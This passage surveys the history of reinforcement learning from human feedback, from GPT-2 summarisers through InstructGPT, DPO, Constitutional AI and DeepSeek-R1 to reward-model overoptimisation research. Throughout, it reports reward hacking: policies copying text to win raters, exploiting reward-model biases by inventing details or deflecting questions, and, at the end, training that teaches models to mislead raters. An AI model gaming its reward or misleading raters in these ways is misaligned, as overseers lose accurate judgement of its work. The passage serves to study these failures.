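The policy trained on 5,000 offline comparisons beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for description. It roughly tied with a policy trained on 20,000 comparisons, and collecting the 5,000 online made no difference. In Pong, by contrast, offline comparisons led to endless rallies. Unlike an untrained Pong agent, which rarely plays well, GPT-2 can already write an occasional cheerful sentence, and the penalty keeps the trained policy's text close to what the raters saw.

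The researchers also trained a policy using a readily available substitute for human judgement, a program trained to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Raters preferred the policy trained on human comparisons 77% of the time. The program evidently could not measure some of the ways a cheerful story differs from a positive review.

### The summariser that copied

Summaries needed more labels. The researchers used posts from Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The main policies trained on 60,000 online comparisons. The next table shows how often three raters, by majority, preferred their summaries to others:

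| Compared with | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The same method with 60,000 offline comparisons | 64% | 65% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy probably beat people's own summaries 96% of the time because it had learned to copy. On Reddit, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the post, and for news the figure was 98%. As the last row shows, raters liked the first three sentences of the text even better.

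The fine-tuned model copied selectively. It opened 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post began with something like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also avoided such openings, so the fine-tuned model may not have learned this from the raters.

Copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, they found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries produced only 8 and 19 accurate ones, because it often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that changed their meaning. The instructions told raters to mark down false statements but did not mention copying, so a policy that copied occasionally at first would have received higher rewards when it did.

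This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so with a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." The rule saved time because raters could check for a copied sentence in seconds, but would have to read the article properly to judge a paraphrase.

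The agreement rates fit this explanation, since raters who share a shortcut will agree with each other more than with someone who doesn't use it. When choosing one of four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters agreed 46% of the time, a rater and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The gap between 46% and 38% is small given the margin of error.

The copying summariser failed in the same way as the robot hand that hovered in front of an object. In both cases the reward model correctly predicted the raters' choices, but the raters were judging something easier than the task. The evaluation could not reveal the problem, because people from the same company, working to the same instructions, judged the final summaries. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

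Copying largely disappeared when training on human comparisons started from the model already trained to imitate human summaries. The resulting model copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences and 30% of its news sentences. But only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model's summaries 80% of the time.

### A reward with the wrong sign

During the project, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was rewarded most for what raters liked least. Such a bug is normally easy to notice, because reversing the whole formula also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language, and the policy ends up writing nonsense. But this bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals cancelled out. The policy still had to write fluent English while seeking the lowest possible score.

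Raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Because training was pushing the policy toward text that raters scored low, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Each low rating made the reward model better at recognizing such text, and so better at steering the policy toward it.

The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. The incident also shows that the KL penalty keeps text fluent whether the reward favors good or bad output.

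### From continuous labelling to batches

Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons during training much as the 2017 team had. They requested labels most often at the start and steadily slowed down, so three quarters of these labels had arrived by the halfway point. The software retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and paused policy training whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

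The researchers concluded that they needed online labels to get the best summaries, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The policy with online labels beat the one with offline labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although each figure compares single training runs. On Reddit, a policy trained on 30,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%, which is only a little smaller than the 64% to 36% advantage and is hard to explain except by luck or noisy judgements. When the researchers read the offline summaries, they found that these were often inaccurate, which supports their conclusion better.

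Online labelling also caused problems that had not mattered for Atari. A fault in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped all three, and the researchers could hardly debug one part without switching off the others. Raters had to return their answers within about 30 minutes, which left the labelling company, Scale AI, too little time to check their work properly. When it identified a careless rater, the reward model had often already trained on that person's answers. The researchers thought poor data was the main limit on the quality of their summaries.

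"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) proposed a compromise called batched data collection. The team collects a large set of comparisons, trains a reward model on them, freezes it and trains a policy against it. Raters then compare texts from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. The delay between rounds can be as long as quality control requires.

### 2020: better labels and larger models

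Stiennon and colleagues, six of whom had worked on the 2019 study, collected human feedback in batches for their next attempt at summarizing Reddit posts. They trained two policies in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. Both had first learned to imitate human summaries, which gave them a better starting point than the 2019 model, which mostly copied sentences from the source text.

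OpenAI's researchers took much more trouble over the raters. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the reward for rushing. New raters practised on summaries the researchers had already judged, and those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not continue. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared two summaries instead of four and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. In one sample, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

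The final data set contained 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the Reddit users in 61% of cases. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

Part of this gain came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies wrote summaries close to the 48-token limit. Correcting statistically for length lowered the larger policy's 70% to 65%. The reward model had learned the same bias. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, raters and the reward model each favored the longer version about 89% of the time.

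The copying had disappeared, and the larger policy's summaries overlapped with the original post slightly less than those of the model it started from. The new instructions and better-supervised raters may have helped. The starting point may also have helped, since it had already cut copying sharply in 2019. The researchers changed all of these and the size of the models at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

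It also leaves open whether comparisons were the best use of the money. The raters worked thousands of hours, and training the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The researchers did not test having the raters spend those hours writing excellent summaries for the model to imitate, because they considered that too expensive. Still, the main result has held up better than many in this field. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an independent reproduction with openly available models, in which quality again improved with model size and the two larger models beat OpenAI's published 1.3-billion-weight policy.

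#### Why frozen reward models worked this time

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that the reward model needed new comparisons while the agent trained. In the 2020 study, however, every policy trained against a frozen reward model. Later rounds of comparisons included summaries from earlier policies, but fewer than a quarter of the comparisons in the final data set involved a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most involved only summaries from people or from models trained by imitation.

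The KL penalty probably made this possible by keeping the policy close to the kind of text that raters had already compared, which reduced the need for new labels. With β at 0.05, the two final policies ended 18 and 14 nats from their starting models.

### Pushing the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using smaller and smaller values of β, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

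The summaries improved at first as the policy moved away from its starting point. Then they got worse, although the reward model predicted that they were still improving. Eventually, higher predicted rewards went with summaries that raters liked less.

The most extreme policy, about 250 nats from the starting model, summarised a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with a complaint, with swearing, about a "policy" that was not in the post. Its summaries of quite different posts used the same misspelled phrases and ended with the same plea for help. They still gave a rough idea of each post, and presumably scored well because they were long, covered the main points and included a request for advice, as Reddit posts often do.

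The reward model's training data contained nothing close to a policy 250 nats from its starting model. Only about 6% of the roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its starting model. Raters also compared summaries chosen by generating up to 63 candidates and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. Picking the best of N moves the output by log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 3.2 for N = 63. At 250 nats, a typical token in a 48-token summary is about 180 times as likely as under the starting model.

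Halving the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 moved the policy five times as far from its start. With this reward model, the policy ended 3.8 nats away at a β of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05. Engineers therefore can't choose a safe value from the formula alone. They have to train several policies and ask people which is best. Later researchers looked for scaling laws that would predict where the decline begins.

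The decline also occurred when the researchers picked summaries by their ROUGE score, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. The learned reward was a better proxy than the formula it replaced, and it could be optimised further before quality fell.

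## 2022 to 2026: assistants trained with and without a reward model

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow written instructions of nearly any kind, using almost the same procedure as for its 2020 summariser (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Christiano and Leike, from the 2017 team, both worked on InstructGPT.

### InstructGPT: demonstrations, rankings, then PPO

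OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train GPT-3 against the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels.

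Each ranking covered four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ranking nine answers conveys up to 18 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two. The researchers applied the 2017 loss to every pair but left out its allowance for raters' mistakes.

Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer had appeared in up to eight updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. This also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

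The reward model had 6 billion weights, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger reward model could be unstable. As in 2020, most comparisons involved answers from models trained only to imitate people.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over the model that had only imitated the contractors' answers. That difference is bigger than Christiano's later remark suggests, which was that imitation worked nearly as well. But InstructGPT was trained on comparisons in addition to the demonstrations, and the result does not show how well imitation would have worked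 if the contractors had put the same extra effort into writing more answers.

A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters in it. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the preferences of particular contractors. Ouyang and colleagues still describe it as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

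### Anthropic's weekly comparisons

Amodei and Brown, also from the 2017 team, had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic. With Bai, Jones and colleagues, they trained an assistant on comparisons from live conversations, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that produced two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked as more helpful. In separate sessions, raters tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

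The 2017 contractors followed a specific guide for each task, but Anthropic's raters mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers started from a model trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations, rather than one trained on demonstrations written by people.

The comparisons came from three kinds of model:

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
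|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, showing the best of several replies (usually 16) as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | None |

The researchers collected the last group of comparisons over about five weeks. They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of very good replies in the data. So about once a week they gave raters their best policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, they offered raters several policies at once, taken from different stages of training.

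Anthropic's method was a slower form of the online labelling used in 2017. Unlike the 2017 team in its Atari runs, Anthropic kept all the old comparisons and left the reward model unchanged within each round.

Bai and colleagues tested the value of newer data by training two reward models, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One was trained only on comparisons of replies from the starting model, and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and raters clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

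This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's 2019 comparison of online and offline labels, because the amount of data and the settings were the same. But it does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixed data came from picking the best of several replies. The researchers also suspect that their raters improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons better regardless of which model wrote the replies.

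Anthropic relied much less on the KL penalty than OpenAI had. The coefficient was 0.001, and the policy usually stayed within 100 nats of its starting point, so the penalty normally lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training with PPO is complicated because the policy has to write new answers throughout, while the software also runs the starting model, the reward model and usually a critic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

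#### The derivation

DPO begins with the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, from the previous section:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

As before, ρ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

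r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute because both models assign a probability to any text, but the second is hard because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer.

The Bradley-Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, it is the same for both and cancels:

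r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[ π*(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π*(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x) ].

Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to the reward, so the researchers in 2017 had to normalize the reward model's output. In DPO, the same property cancels the one term in the reward that is infeasible to compute.

The last step is to put this difference into the 2017 loss, with the policy being trained, π, in place of π*. If raters preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

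loss = −log[ 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) ],

where d = β log[ π(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x) ].

Training adjusts the policy's weights to reduce this loss, in the same way as it would adjust a reward model's.

#### A numerical example

Take the previous section's example of a prompt with only two possible replies, with β at 1. Working backwards from the probabilities gives:

| | First reply | Second reply |
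|---|---|---|
| Probability under the starting model | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| β log(best policy / starting model) | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| Actual reward | 0 | 1 |

Both recovered rewards are too low by β log Z(x), which is 0.16, but the difference between them is exactly 1. For that difference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the second reply.

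DPO can find the same policy without being given the rewards. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the second reply. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so the difference d is 0, the predicted chance is 50% and the average loss is 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the predicted chance is 73%. This requires d to be 1, which happens only when the policy writes the second reply 23% of the time.

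The policy still usually writes the reply that most raters like less, because a β of 1 holds it close to the starting model.

#### What DPO kept

DPO keeps the comparison and loss used in 2017, and the pull towards a fixed starting model used in 2019. As in 2017, surprising votes count for more. Each vote raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other with a strength of β(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of that vote. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any reward a Bradley-Terry model could learn, up to a constant for each prompt.

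In its first tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Both methods trained models on the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its summariser. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments.

The PPO models may have been weaker than they could have been. OpenAI's raters had preferred its larger 2020 policy to human-written summaries about 70% of the time, although people and GPT-4 may judge differently. In a test on dialogue, the public PPO model did no better than a base model without such training. A smaller experiment on film reviews gives clearer evidence of a problem with PPO. A program that classified reviews as positive or negative supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO trained on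 the true reward, so an inaccurate reward model cannot explain the result.

The largest model in these tests had 6 billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the method's main advantages as simpler implementation and more stable training.

#### Whether online data still helps

PPO with a frozen reward model uses offline labels, but the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. Basic DPO trains only on a fixed set of answer pairs, normally generated by the starting model. The policy therefore cannot search for new answers that a reward model overrates, as the Pong agent did, but it also gets no feedback on the new answers it learns to generate.

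The loss depends only on how the two answers in a pair compare, so it can fall even when both become less likely. For example, it falls if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the other to a tenth of its earlier value. This can cause trouble because the probability taken from both goes to other texts, which may be ones no rater has seen.

In the Reddit experiment, this seems to have done little harm, since DPO beat PPO with the same comparisons even though PPO also used extra unlabeled prompts. Anthropic's experiment shows that comparing better and more recent answers helps, whichever training method then uses them. DPO can use such data too, if engineers collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and train again. The evidence that fresh comparisons help is stronger than the evidence for using reinforcement learning on a fixed set of comparisons.

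### Comparisons made by a language model

Human raters are slow, and it is not clear from their answers what they were looking for. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a language model for one part of the task, choosing the less harmful of two replies. The researchers wrote 16 short principles for the model to apply. One is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

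Before this stage, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to the principles. The researchers trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers, and the new model wrote the pairs of replies for comparison.

For each pair, the software drew one principle at random and asked a language model, called the feedback model, to answer "A" or "B". It recorded the probability of each answer, not just the choice. If the feedback model gave A a probability of 0.7, the label was (0.7, 0.3), whereas a person who chose A would have given (1, 0). The 2017 loss works unchanged with such labels. They worked much better than labels rounded to a definite choice, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

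The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons, all about harmlessness, and from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before. People still supplied over 40% of the comparisons, but changing what counted as harmful now required editing a principle instead of collecting new labels.

The program that made the synthetic labels in 2017 used the true reward. A language model judging harmlessness has no such reward to use, so it can make mistakes that are hard to detect.

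Raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons, and equally helpful. But the test favoured the new method, because the researchers told these raters to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that evaded the question. The raters whose comparisons trained the other assistant had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. The experiment shows that a language model can apply a written standard well enough to train another model, but not that it judges better than people given the same instructions.

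### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need no judge of quality because a program can check the results. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero on such tasks, without demonstrations or comparisons. The reward was the sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

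This returns to the kind of reward that Atari agents normally train on, and it suits the tasks that Amodei contrasted with conversation in 2017.

The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on each update but drops the critic. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

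Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. As with comparisons, adding the same constant to every reward has no effect.

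R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its own steps without being shown how.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had dealt with such exploitation by continually retraining their reward model, which was small enough to make this practical.

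The KL penalty also changed. Its coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty therefore slowed changes to the policy without tying it permanently to its starting point.

#### Where DeepSeek still needed a reward model

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also of limited use for writing and general questions, where no program can check the answer. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore added training to imitate selected examples and a second round of reinforcement learning that included learned rewards.

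The researchers trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It scored each pair four times, with the answers in random order to reduce the effect of position. The researchers averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers to keep the reward model from favoring longer ones.

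DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This model scored each answer individually instead of comparing answers.

The second round used these learned rewards in only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the researchers found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that such rewards became practical only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

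### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Companies still use human comparisons but publish little about how. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card's short account of training mentions post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in Claude's constitution, but not a reward model.

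Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used after pretraining, alongside instruction and reinforcement-learning data. The 2026 *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that earlier card for its training data. A set of online notes titled *Gemini 2.5* lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as training stages for the older Gemini 2.5 models. According to these notes, the model itself helped with quality control at these stages.

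OpenAI attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". That wording could refer to human raters, learned reward models or programs that check answers.

These documents show that Anthropic and Google still collect or use human preferences, but not whether those preferences train a separate reward model, the policy directly as in DPO, or both. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) had already criticized companies for rarely releasing reward models or testing them rigorously, even though these models determine which values a system learns.

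### Ensembles, choice of questions and raters' mistakes

The 2017 team averaged the predictions of three reward models. InstructGPT's policy and Anthropic's were each trained on a single reward model. DeepSeek-R1 used one for helpfulness and another for safety, but each prompt went to only one of them. These later projects probably didn't average several models because of the compute required, since a 2017 reward model for a robot had a few thousand weights and Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. Anthropic also trained pairs of reward models on separate halves of its data, but it used the second to check policies trained on the first rather than averaging the two.

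Some of the averaging is now done on the labels. Bai and colleagues found in *Constitutional AI* that drawing from 16 principles produced a more robust reward model than using one throughout, and DeepSeek averaged four judgements of each pair.

The 2017 team chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed, but this has not become standard. OpenAI took many of its prompts from customers, and Anthropic's raters chose their own topics. When Anthropic used a reward model to select replies, it picked those with the highest scores, which is closer to Akrour's idea of showing the expert promising behaviour. DeepSeek discarded pairs without a clear winner, and Anthropic left out comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, whereas the 2017 team had trained on ties.

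The loss functions of InstructGPT, Anthropic's first assistant and DPO leave out the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, even though raters were still unreliable. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own raters only about 63% of the time. But people disagree most about close pairs, and the plain Bradley-Terry formula already allows for that. The 2017 correction matters mainly for pairs where one option is obviously better. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model's probabilities were very accurate without it.

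A stronger correction helped when the rater was a language model. In some of the constitutional experiments, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, and then usually gave one reply a probability close to 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to write more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. A label of 60% trains the reward model to score the preferred reply log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the other and no higher. The 2017 allowance for rater error set no such limit, so the difference in score between two clips could keep growing as long as raters agreed.

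## 2022 to 2026: the same failures in language models

In the robot and Atari experiments, reward hacking had several causes. Reward models were wrong about unfamiliar behaviour, raters misjudged what they saw, and some raters rewarded something other than the task. Researchers have since found all three problems in language models, often in forms that are harder to notice.

### How far a policy can push a reward model

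Stiennon and colleagues had shown that summaries get worse if a policy moves too far from its starting model, but measuring this precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, then optimised a language model against each one. As with the synthetic labels of 2017, they could measure how much the policy had really improved by using a known reward that was hidden during training.

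The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the software writes n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest, the gold score is

R = d(a − b·d).

With reinforcement learning, it is

R = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and R is zero for the starting policy. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. For the best of 1,000 answers, the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or 5.9 nats, so d is 2.43 and R is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or 0.95. The same constants give:

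| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit data for up to 60,000. The gold score declines more gradually with reinforcement learning. The second formula implies that the score returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

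One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the small model scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however. The small model's highest-scoring answer among 30,000, which was about potholes, had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

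#### Why the score falls

Random errors in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If true quality and the error both follow bell curves and are independent, then

expected true quality = predicted quality × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

with both qualities measured from their averages. When the two variances are equal, an answer with a predicted quality of 2 is really worth 1 on average. Half the apparent gain is false, but a higher prediction still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data, where the link between predicted and true quality weakens or reverses. The same thing happened to the Pong reward model that had seen only early play.

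Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with five times as many weights gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. The penalty in OpenAI's 2020 summariser may therefore have helped only by keeping the policy close to the initial one.

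Their formula also estimates how much fresh comparisons help. If engineers cover the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69bd, while going from five to six adds 0.18bd. This assumes a and b stay the same in every round, which nobody had tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows the decline but helps less each time.

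#### Other methods and other reward models

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

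What a policy learns to exploit depends on the reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models that were equally accurate but had different biases. Neither checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific statements, and in 97% to 100% of tests, policies trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward did not appear in the gold score.

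A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) lost 43 percentage points of accuracy during training while its reward rose. Of its answers to 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became about 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

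A reward model's accuracy on ordinary tests does little to predict this failure, as Tien and colleagues had found with simulated robots. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that give only a verdict with ones that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning models did better on fixed test sets but were usually worse as a source of reward during training.

### Do several reward models help?

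The 2017 team averaged three reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that an average is not a cautious estimate, because one model's large error can outweigh the others' correct scores. It describes taking the lowest score instead, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose three reward models give one answer 1, 1 and 4, and another answer 1.5 each:

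| Way of combining the scores | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If the 4 is a mistake, averaging trains the policy towards the wrong answer, while the other two rules do not. But those two rules also penalise a good answer that only one model scores highly.

An ensemble of reward models cannot correct an error that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models for language beat single ones but did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretraining run and differed only in their later training on comparisons. Separate pretraining makes errors more independent, but it is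 very expensive for a large model.

Even separately pretrained reward models in an ensemble learn from the same comparisons, so if most raters prefer longer answers, every model can learn to score them higher. An ensemble can therefore partly correct for a reward model that extrapolates badly, but it cannot correct errors in the raters' judgments.

### Raters who approve of wrong answers

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment left out mistakes by the raters. Their example was the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes language models better at causing raters to make such mistakes.

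The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-weight model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained the model with PPO against a reward model fitted either to human judgements of such arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

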